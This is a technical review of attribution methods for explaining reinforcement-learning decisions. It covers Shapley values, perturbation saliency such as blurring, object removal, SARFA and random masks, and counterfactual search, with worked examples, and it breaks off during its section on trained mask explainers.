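# Learned Explainers and Perturbation Methods for Attributing Reinforcement Learning Decisions

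## What does it mean for a policy to rely on an input feature?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards it collects by acting in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a stretch of road. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an available action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the function that turns a state into an action or into a probability for each action. The policy is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to work out its rule by reading them, and many researchers now try to explain such networks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of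 steps or a single choice of action. Attribution methods explain a single choice by tracing it back to the parts of the state that produced it.

A feature is a part of the state that can receive credit for a decision. In the Atari game Pong, a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) cropped and shrank each frame to an 80 × 80 square of grey values between 0 and 1, so their network received 6,400 numbers per frame. Each number is a feature, though a researcher could also choose larger features, such as the ball or a paddle. A single frame doesn't show where the ball is heading, so the network also needs some history. Greydanus and colleagues gave their network a memory that carries over from frame to frame. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*,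 Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) fed their Pong networks the last four frames together.

In Pong, an episode is one full game. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones discounted, and training aims to make it large. A value function estimates the return. The state-value is the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy from there, and the action-value is the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows its policy. The network that Greydanus and colleagues trained outputs both a probability for each joystick move and an estimate of the state-value, and a feature can affect one without affecting the other.

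An attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, for one output in one state. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a prediction. When the features are pixels, researchers draw the scores as a heatmap over the frame, called a saliency map. Whether a bright patch over the ball means that the agent relies on the ball depends on what the scores measure.

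Most attribution methods began with image classifiers, and policies differ from classifiers in ways that affect how an attribution map should be read. A picture of a cat has one right label, but several actions in a game may be about equally good. Delfosse and colleagues point out that three of the joystick commands in Pong (fire, left and right) have the same effect as doing nothing. A feature can therefore determine the action without affecting the return. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that follows a road sign and turns right at a junction, where a left turn would have led to the same destination by a route of equal length. The sign determines which way the car turns but has no influence on how far it travels.

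Each action an agent takes also changes what it observes next, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, draw this as a loop in which the hidden state of the game produces pixels, the network turns pixels into an action, and the action alters the game. An attribution for one frame covers only the step from pixels to action, so it doesn't explain how the agent got into the situation it is responding to.

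### Causal dependence

A policy depends causally on a feature if changing only that feature can change the policy's output. Formally, the policy π depends on feature i in state s if there is a state s′, identical to s except in feature i, for which π(s′) differs from π(s). A change in action probabilities counts as a change in output. For example, the output changes if the probability of "up" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, even if "up" is still the most probable action.

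The causation here is that of a piece of machinery. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the inputs of an algorithm as the causes of its output, whatever causal relations hold among the things in the world that the inputs describe. This makes the problem far easier than causal inference in medicine or economics, because a researcher can write any numbers into the input and run the network again. They express the idea with the do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality:

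$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})]$$

The left side is the expected output Y when someone sets the features in the group T by hand. The right side computes it by fixing those features, drawing all the others from their usual joint distribution, and averaging the output of the function f. The result can differ from the average output over cases in which the features in T happened to have those values. Suppose f returns its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. The second input then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it would not affect the output.

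Sarpong and Commey take a more cautious view: most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and these become causal only under assumptions that few papers state. The two positions differ less than they seem to. Rerunning a network on an altered input does measure an effect on the network's output, but that isn't enough to establish what would happen if the ball itself moved, because other things in the game move with it.

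Pong is a real example of this. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation above 99% between their vertical positions. They had built an agent that converts its input into readable quantities and chooses actions with a decision tree. In the state they inspected, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To test this, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the readable agent and ordinary deep networks, all trained on the normal game, dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps for the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible basis for playing Pong.

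Hiding the opponent produces frames unlike any in training, and a network might fail on them just because they are unfamiliar. But Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, report that scores also fall in a second variant, where the opponent stays visible but stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Every object in those frames is familiar, but the opponent's movement is no longer linked to the ball's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found large drops on simplified versions of other Atari games across several algorithms and network designs, and attributed them to similar shortcuts.

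Good play is weak evidence about which features a policy depends on. People tend to assume that a competent Pong agent watches the ball, as a human player does. In a small experiment, Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels at the top of each frame to encode the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents that could copy it. They could not tell from behaviour alone which agents had these pixels and which were in a control group whose extra pixels were random. When 31 students watched an agent trained with the expert's moves play Breakout, another ball-and-paddle game, about two thirds named the ball as the main thing it used.

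### Sufficient sets, necessary sets and the Shapley value

Altering one feature at a time is the simplest test of dependence, but features often act in groups. A set of features is sufficient for an action if the policy still chooses that action when only those features keep their values. A set is necessary if removing it, with everything else in place, changes the action. Removing a feature means replacing it with a reference value, such as black, a blur, the background, or a value drawn from data. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call necessity and sufficiency the building blocks of all successful explanations.

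The smallest region of an image that alone allows a confident classification can differ greatly from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) looked for both in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. In a photograph of seals, part of one animal's face with its whiskers was enough to keep the classifier over 90% confident. Preventing the classification required removing a much larger region, because the classifier could still recognize any seal left in view.

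Sufficiency and necessity also come in degrees. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set of features as ε-sufficient if keeping only that set gives an output within ε of the original, and as ε-necessary if removing the set gives an output within ε of the baseline, which is the output when no feature is known. This is a demanding version of necessity, because removing a set can change the model's answer without bringing the output that close to the baseline. A set can easily be sufficient without being necessary, since the features outside it may carry the same information.

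A set of pixels that is sufficient for a classifier's label can stop being sufficient when more of the image is restored. Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an example in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They found a set of pixels that a standard classifier labels "ladybug", the same label it gives the full photograph. Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changed the label to a young newt. Finding a sufficient set therefore shows only how the classifier labels one masked image, unless someone also tests the larger sets that contain it.

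The Shapley value takes account of all the sets at once. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together, and Beechey and colleagues apply it to policies by treating the features as the players. It starts from a characteristic function v, which assigns a number to every subset of features: here, the probability of the chosen action when the agent knows only the features in that subset. With F for the full set of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

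$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

Suppose the features are revealed one by one. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in v when i is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each party has a Shapley value of one third, even the one with two seats.

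Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to the difference between v with everything known and v with nothing known. Players who contribute equally to every coalition score equally, and a player who never contributes scores zero. If a game is a weighted sum of two other games, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

These guarantees hold relative to v, which someone has to choose because an ordinary policy expects a complete state and isn't defined when features are missing. Beechey and colleagues mainly average the policy over the states the agent visits that share the known values. The alternative is to fill in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, and the choice matters when features are correlated. An exact calculation is also infeasible for an input of 6,400 pixels, because a set of n features has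 2ⁿ subsets.

### One policy and three answers

Suppose a vehicle has two hazard sensors, A and B. Its policy brakes with probability 0.9 if at least one sensor is on and with probability 0.1 if both are off. Both are currently on, and we remove a sensor by switching its reading to off. The probability of braking, v, is then 0.9 if we keep A, B or both, and 0.1 if we keep neither.

Removing either sensor alone leaves the other on, and the probability of braking stays at 0.9, so each sensor scores 0. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the vehicle's braking doesn't depend on its sensors.

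The Shapley value averages each sensor's contribution over the two orders in which the sensors can be added. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, B adds 0.8 and A adds nothing. Sensor A therefore receives ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4, and so does B. The two scores add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

The smallest sufficient mask keeps the fewest readings needed to hold the probability at 0.9. Keeping none is not enough, but keeping either A or B alone is. A search has to return one of them, and which one depends on an arbitrary detail such as its starting point.

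| Procedure | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one sensor at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Smallest sufficient mask | 1 (or 0) | 0 (or 1) |

All of these results are correct. The zeros are the right answer for an engineer who wants to know what happens if one sensor fails. The Shapley values divide the credit fairly, though no removal in this example changes the braking probability by 0.4. The mask correctly shows that one sensor is enough, but it doesn't show that the other would also have been enough.

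Causal dependence is defined with the other features left as they were, so in this example the output responds to A only when B is off. The policy as a function depends on both sensors, but in this particular state its output depends on neither of them alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Kelly and Chockler use Joseph Halpern's definition of actual cause, which allows a cause to consist of several variables together. Under this definition, the pair of readings causes the braking, since switching both off is the smallest change that makes a difference. By Halpern's convention, each reading in the pair also counts as a cause.

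Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe the same structure in a small neural network and call it saturation. Two inputs both equal 1, and setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Ties between masks also occur outside toy examples. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divided photographs into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for minimal combinations of patches that keep a classifier confident. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports such a search on 5,000 images, requiring the classifier to keep at least 90% of its original confidence. About 30% of the images had more than one minimal set, even when the sets could share at most one patch. The rate for game-playing policies may well differ.

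Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Some of that disagreement may be error, but the two-sensor policy shows that methods would still disagree if they all worked perfectly.

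### Two families of method

Perturbation methods apply the definition of causal dependence directly. They alter part of the state, run the policy again and measure how much its output changes. Greydanus and colleagues, for instance, blur one small patch of the frame at a time. Each run of the policy is a query, and the whole procedure must be repeated for every new state. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) identifies their major advantage as working on any model without access to its internals.

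Learned explainers do most of their computation in advance, during training. The idea developed in image classification, where Dabkowski and Gal objected that searching for a good mask normally takes more than 100 steps for each image. They trained a second network on 250,000 images to predict the mask, after which it could process more than a hundred images a second. Such explainers are also called amortised, because the computation used in training is spread over all the explanations that follow. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) sets out a general objective for masks, based on the classifier's output for the modified image, and trains a masking model to meet it. The objective can therefore be chosen separately from whether to search or train. Dabkowski and Gal also preferred training because a search on a single image can settle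 on a mask that exploits quirks of the classifier, which is harder for a network that must produce masks for every image. The drawback is that the mask for a new state is a prediction, which may be wrong about the policy in that state, and checking it requires further queries to the policy.

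## How do perturbation methods find the features behind an action?

Perturbation methods differ mainly in which parts of the state they alter and how they score the resulting change in the policy's output. Many build on the method Greydanus and colleagues designed for Atari games.

### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues start with the current frame and a copy that they have blurred all over. To alter the region around pixel (i, j), they take the pixels near that point from the blurred copy and the others from the original, with a gradual transition between the two:

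$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here I_t is the frame at time t, A(I_t) is its blurred copy, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask M(i, j) is a soft round spot that is strongest at (i, j) and fades outwards with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the spot covers the ball in Pong, the ball blurs into its surroundings and the frame shows only roughly where the ball is.

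They then run the network on the altered frame and compare the outputs. The network produces one raw number per action, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The policy score of a location is half the squared change in the logits:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

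In this formula π_u stands for the logits, I₁:ₜ for all the frames up to time t, and I′₁:ₜ for the same frames with only the last one altered. If blurring a patch moves two logits from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.4 and 1.2, the patch scores ½ × (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.2. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. The value score applies the same idea to the network's estimate V of the state-value:

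$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\bigr)^2$$

Scoring all 6,400 pixels would take 6,400 queries, plus one for the untouched frame. Greydanus and colleagues score only every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives a grid of 16 × 16 = 256 locations and 257 queries per frame. Each query is used for both the policy map and the value map. They then enlarge the maps to the size of the frame and overlay them on it, with policy in blue and value in red.

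The maps changed the researchers' view of how their Pong agent wins. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, the researchers had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the ball approached, the policy map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves, which works because the ball and the opponent behave predictably.

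Another possible reading is that a network with memory still works out where the ball is from earlier frames, since the blur affects only the latest one. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the network's memory vector by 1% and found that the policy's output changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, in both Pong and Breakout. They add that the policy may simply be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

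### Removing whole objects

A bright patch on a heatmap can cover several things at once. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore scored objects. Their agents use a deep Q-network, which outputs an estimated action-value, or Q-value, for each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. To find the objects, they slide a small template picture of each kind across the frame and look for matches. They then paint over one object with the background colour and compute

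$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where a is the action the agent chose and s_o is the state without the object. A positive w means that the agent expects a higher return with the object present. A negative w means that the estimate improves when the object disappears, as one would expect for a ghost closing in on Ms. Pac-Man. The squared scores of Greydanus and colleagues lose this sign.

Iyer and colleagues count 2k forward passes for k objects. The original state needs only one pass, so k + 1 are enough, or 11 for a frame with ten objects. Keeping the number this low depends on having a list of objects. The method can't attribute a decision to anything without a template, and templates for the ball and paddles would not have revealed the pixels that Greydanus and colleagues planted in their frames.

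Object maps are easier to read than pixel maps, but they are still hard to use. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of the game with object maps and asked whether the map matched the clip. Participants answered correctly 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Changes that affect every action

An object can also receive a high score even if it is irrelevant to the choice of action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move White could make, so both earlier methods mark it as important. Similarly, the logit score of Greydanus and colleagues is positive for a patch that raises every logit by the same amount, even though this leaves all the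 probabilities unchanged.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), starts by applying the softmax to the Q-values. This gives each action a share P(s, a) that depends only on how its Q-value compares with the others. With â for the chosen action and s′ for the altered state, the drop in its share is

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Puri and colleagues also want to discount features that mainly affect the other actions. They leave out â, apply the softmax to the remaining Q-values, and measure how far this distribution moves using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity K:

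$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The score is a harmonic mean, so it is small whenever either of its terms is small. A harmonic mean suits positive numbers, so the score makes sense for features whose removal lowers the chosen action's share.

The invented Q-values below show how this works for an agent that chooses "up". The squared change is half the sum of the squared changes in the Q-values. This is Greydanus and colleagues' formula with Q-values in place of logits.

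| Feature removed | Q(up) | Q(stay) | Q(down) | Share of "up" | Squared change | Object saliency w | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | | | |
| A | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.67 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.24 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

Removing feature A lowers every Q-value by 2, while removing feature B lowers only the Q-value of "up", also by 2. Object saliency doesn't distinguish the two features because the Q-value of "up" falls by the same amount in both cases. SARFA gives A a score of 0 because the agent still prefers "up" by the same margin without it, even though A has the largest squared change.

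Feature C is harder to judge because removing it makes "down" more attractive without changing the value of "up". A black pawn has the same role in the chess position, where removing it makes a different bishop move better for White. Puri and colleagues consider such features irrelevant to the move. In the table, however, removing C would make the agent switch from "up" to "down", so its action does depend on C by the definition of causal dependence. SARFA falls between these two views, since its similarity term lowers C's score only from 0.59 to 0.48. The method is better suited to finding features that support the chosen action than features that rule out the alternatives.

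The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every Q-value by ten leaves the agent's choices unchanged but makes the softmax much sharper, which changes both Δp and K.

Some evidence suggests that SARFA separates the choice of action from the value of the state. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André found that the other methods they tested regularly highlighted the on-screen score display, while none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The display is a good indicator of the current state's value but is little help in choosing a direction.

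Puri and colleagues also gave chess puzzles to 40 players. The players solved 72% with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, and 25% with maps from Iyer and colleagues' method. SARFA's maps evidently helped players find the pieces that matter for the solution, but those may not be the pieces that mattered most in the engine's own calculation.

### Redundant features

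All three methods alter one thing at a time, so they can miss features that carry the same information, as with the two hazard sensors. In Pong, blurring the ball might change the network's output very little, because the network could infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle instead.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure such overlap directly. If v(S) is the result when the policy has only the inputs in the set S, the interaction between inputs i and j is

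$$I_{i,j} = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

averaged over many choices of S. A negative number suggests redundancy, since the two inputs together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. For the two sensors, with S empty, it is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8.

Kim and Park applied this to a robot policy on 30 simulated tasks. They divided each task into phases, replaced particular inputs (a camera view, the robot's joint readings or the instruction) during particular phases, and recorded whether the robot still succeeded. Among pairs of inputs with a negative interaction, the later input contributed about 3.3 times as much to success when the earlier one was missing. The direction of this effect follows from how they selected the pairs, but its size suggests that testing inputs one at a time can badly underestimate what a policy can use.

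Testing every pair of features soon becomes impractical. The 256 locations on Greydanus and colleagues' grid form 32,640 pairs, and three or more features can also be redundant together.

### Random masks and linear fits

Random sampling avoids going through the combinations one by one. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, in a different random pattern each time. Their method was made for image classifiers, and applying it to a policy only requires replacing the classifier's confidence with the Q-value or probability of the chosen action. If f is that output and M₁ to M_N are the masks, the score of pixel λ is

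$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{p\,N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_k)\, M_k(\lambda)$$

where p is the probability of keeping a pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask turns the hidden pixels black. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows, the score is essentially the average output over the masks that keep the pixel.

To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a small grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, and shift it by a random amount so that the cells don't always fall in the same place. Drawing a separate random value for every pixel would create too many possible masks to sample well, and scattered changes to single pixels can make a network's output change erratically. For Atari agents, Huber and colleagues chose 1,000 masks from an 8 × 8 grid, with p = 0.5.

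Some of these masks hide two redundant features together, which reveals their influence. With p = 0.5, each of the two hazard sensors scores 0.9, while a third sensor with no effect on braking scores 0.7. An irrelevant feature receives the average output over all masks rather than zero, so only differences between scores are informative.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed for any classifier, fits a simple model to the policy's behaviour around one state. For an image, a segmentation algorithm first divides the frame into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The method then blacks out random combinations of superpixels, queries the policy on each altered frame, and chooses the weights w to minimise

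$$\sum_{k} \kappa(z_k)\Bigl[f(I_{z_k}) - \Bigl(w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_{kj}\Bigr)\Bigr]^2$$

Here z_kj is 1 if superpixel j is intact in sample k and 0 if it is blacked out, and κ gives more weight to samples that resemble the original frame. The weight w_j becomes the score of superpixel j.

A linear model adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent a case where either feature alone is enough. If every combination has equal weight, the fit for the two sensors gives each a score of 0.4, which is a reasonable division, but it also predicts a braking probability of 1.1 when both are on. The scores also depend on the segmentation, because all the pixels in a superpixel receive the same score. If the segmentation algorithm merges the ball with the background behind it, taking more samples won't separate them.

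### Reference values and patch size

The network sees whatever replaces a hidden region, so the replacement can itself affect the output. Greydanus and colleagues chose blur because a grey square adds new edges and a new colour. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. They also found that blur can fail to hide a small region, because a good classifier can often fill it in from its surroundings, so the output hardly changes.

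For Atari frames, the choice of perturbation determines which features can receive credit. Black is close to the background colour in most games, so a black patch deletes an object but does almost nothing to empty space. Blurring a uniform area also leaves it unchanged, so it scores exactly zero even if the agent relies on that area being empty. A grey patch in the same place looks like a new object.

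Huber and colleagues measured how much this matters. They made saliency maps with black and with grey patches, then tested them by starting from a fully hidden frame and restoring the pixels in order of importance, 84 at a time. If a map has picked out the right pixels, the agent's Q-value should rise early, and the area under the curve should be large. They ran the test from an all-black frame and from a frame of random pixel values. These are the average results for 1,000 states of Ms. Pac-Man:

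| How the map was made | Restoring from black | Restoring from random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map, for comparison | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Maps made with each kind of patch score well on one test and worse than a random map on the other. Results varied widely between states, with standard deviations above 3 for the two high scores, but the same reversal between black and grey appears in Frostbite and Space Invaders, though not in Breakout. Results with blur also depend on the test. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA maps made with blur did better than those made with black circles when the test started from random pixels, and much worse when it started from black. A map therefore shows how sensitive the policy is to one kind of alteration, and a researcher has to decide which kind is meaningful for the task.

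*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a comparison of image classifiers, notes that larger patches reduce computation in proportion to their area but make the map coarser. When Huber and colleagues tuned their methods on ten game states, shrinking black squares from 2 × 2 pixels to single pixels raised a combined test score from 2.33 to 6.76 but increased the time per map from 2.8 to 10.9 seconds.

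Smaller circles did not always score better with blur. A radius of one pixel scored 2.21, while a radius of two scored 3.08. Blurring a one-pixel circle probably removes too little information, as Petsiuk and colleagues observed with classifiers.

### Robot policies in 2026

Researchers still use these methods, often with only small changes. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up saliency scores by object and tracked the totals through training. In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency for two value-based algorithms, but only about 20% for two algorithms that train a policy directly. Changing the bricks' colour ruined the value-based agents' play but barely affected the others. The main saliency maps came from a method that traces relevance backwards through the network, but perturbation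 maps showed the same difference between the two kinds of algorithm.

Perturbation methods need a different score for robots, because a robot's action is usually a list of continuous quantities such as joint angles. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents with learned models of their environment, covers one patch at a time and records how much the policy's average action changes. Like object saliency, *VLA-Trace* (2026) works with whole regions. It masks the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background, and measures how often the robot still completes its task.

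Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, adapted random masks to π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They had fine-tuned it on 3,600 demonstrations by supervised learning, without rewards, but this makes no difference to a perturbation method. They draw 100 random masks on a 7 × 7 grid, enlarge them, and replace the hidden parts of the image with a blurred copy. Their Interventional Significance Score is

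$$S = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(\tilde V_k) - a^{*} \rVert^2\,(1 - m_k)$$

where a* is the action for the original images, Ṽ_k is the input under mask m_k, and p is the probability of keeping a cell. RISE credits the pixels that a mask keeps when the output is high. This score credits the pixels that a mask hides when the action changes.

Zhang and colleagues justify the squared distance by assuming that the policy's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width around one typical movement, which makes the squared distance proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered action distributions. They acknowledge that the assumption fails when several quite different movements would work. For example, a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side might switch sides after a small change in the image, and the score would be large even though both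 routes are good.

Their algorithm treats p as the probability of keeping a cell, but their tuning experiment calls it the masking ratio, so the chosen value of 0.3 could mean that masks hide 70% of the image or 30%. They picked 100 masks and p = 0.3 because this combination disturbed the robot's action least, which doesn't show how precisely 100 masks estimate the scores. One map took about 5 seconds to compute, compared with 0.08 seconds for a single action, so the method can only analyze actions after they happen.

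The maps seem to be related to how well the robot performs. Zhang and colleagues took the highest-scoring 10% of each map and calculated how much of it fell on background irrelevant to the task. Across 41 tasks, the robot tended to succeed less often when this share was larger (a correlation of −0.77). Of these tasks, 18 came from the training set, where the robot succeeded 59% of the time, and 23 were new, where it succeeded 24% of the time. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

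### Searching for the smallest change

A researcher can also look for the smallest change to a state that would make the agent act differently. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do this for policies that always choose the same action in the same state, in environments that a short list of variables can describe. The distance between two states is

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| \; + \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}(x_j \neq x'_j)$$

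Moving an object by one square counts as 1, and so does changing a category, such as a colour, to any other.

The search begins at the state in question and queries the policy on every state one step away. It continues to the neighbours of each state where the action is the same, and records each state where the action differs without searching beyond it. The nearest recorded states are the minimal counterfactuals, and the connected set of states with an unchanged action is the robustness region. This procedure can find redundant features because it tries pairs of changes when no single change alters the action. It also doesn't need black, grey or blur as replacement values, since it changes each variable to another of its possible values.

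Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and a fully trained agent chooses to pick the passenger up. The robustness region contains only three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changes the action. This is the right pattern because the destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi.

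In another state, the trained agent drives south towards the passenger, and the region contains 125 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drives north from the same position, and its region contains only that state. A small region can therefore reflect either a precise rule or a confused policy, and the counterfactuals help distinguish the two.

These answers are exact for the policy, but "smallest" depends on how the user defines the variables. Some of the altered states may also be impossible to reach in the game, so the policy may never have been trained on them. The larger obstacle is the number of states to search. In an 80 × 80 frame with 256 grey levels, changing one pixel by one level already gives up to 12,800 neighbouring states, and a person would notice hardly any of those changes. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shortened search that stops once it finds the nearest counterfactuals,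 but they caution that changes to raw pixels may be hard to interpret.

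## How is a separate network trained to mark those features?

Most learned explainers for policies follow the same recipe. The researchers freeze the policy, so that its parameters no longer change, let it act, and record the states it visits. The explainer, a second network, takes a recorded state s and outputs a mask m with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Blending the state with a reference value r gives the masked state:

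$$\tilde s = m \odot s + (1-m) \odot r$$

A pixel with a mask value of 1 stays as it was, and a pixel with a value of 0 takes the reference value. The frozen policy then runs on the masked state, and training adjusts the explainer's parameters θ to reduce a loss such as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\, D(\pi(\tilde s), \pi(s)) + \alpha\,\overline{m_\theta(s)} \,\bigr]$$

Here D measures how much the policy's output has changed, the bar stands for the average mask value, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes keeping pixels. The expectation is an average over the recorded states. Researchers call the first part action matching, because it makes the policy act on the masked state as it does on the full one. The policy's own outputs serve as the target, so nobody has to label pixels by hand.

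### What each term prevents

An explainer trained only on action matching can achieve a perfect score with a useless mask that is 1 everywhere, because the masked state is then identical to the original and the policy's output cannot change. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained an explainer for image classifiers and noted that without a size term, nothing would push it to hide any of the image. The size term alone would be minimized by an empty mask. With both terms, keeping a pixel lowers the total loss only if it reduces the action-matching term by more than it increases the size term.

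Even with a size penalty, the mask network may learn to dim the whole frame instead of selecting pixels. A mask value of 0.3 at every pixel incurs the same penalty as keeping 30% of the pixels intact, so if the policy acts normally on a dim frame, uniform dimming can satisfy both terms of the loss. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, raise this problem for image classifiers. They penalise the distance between the distribution of mask values and a target distribution concentrated near 0 and 1. They also train the classifier together with the mask network, so their masks explain a classifier that has adapted to masked images. A researcher explaining a finished policy can use the same penalty but cannot train the policy jointly with the mask network.

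Dabkowski and Gal included two further terms in the objective for their image explainer:

$$L(m) = -\log f_c(x_m) + \lambda_1\,\overline{m} + \lambda_2\,TV(m) + \lambda_3\,\bigl[f_c(x_{1-m})\bigr]^{\beta}$$

In this formula, f_c is the classifier's probability for class c, x_m is the image with only the region the mask selects, and x_{1−m} is the image with only the rest. The bar again stands for the average mask value, and the constants λ₁ to λ₃ and β set how much each term counts. The first term pushes the mask to keep enough of the image for the classifier to recognise class c. The last term penalises any probability the classifier still assigns to class c from the rest of the image alone.

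The example of the two hazard sensors shows what the reversed mask adds. With only action matching and a size penalty, the explainer selects one sensor, say A. Sensor B is still on in the discarded part, so the policy brakes with probability 0.9 on that part too. The reversed-mask term pushes the mask to include both sensors, because the probability of braking on the discarded part falls to 0.1 only when that part contains neither, and the mask is then both sufficient and necessary.

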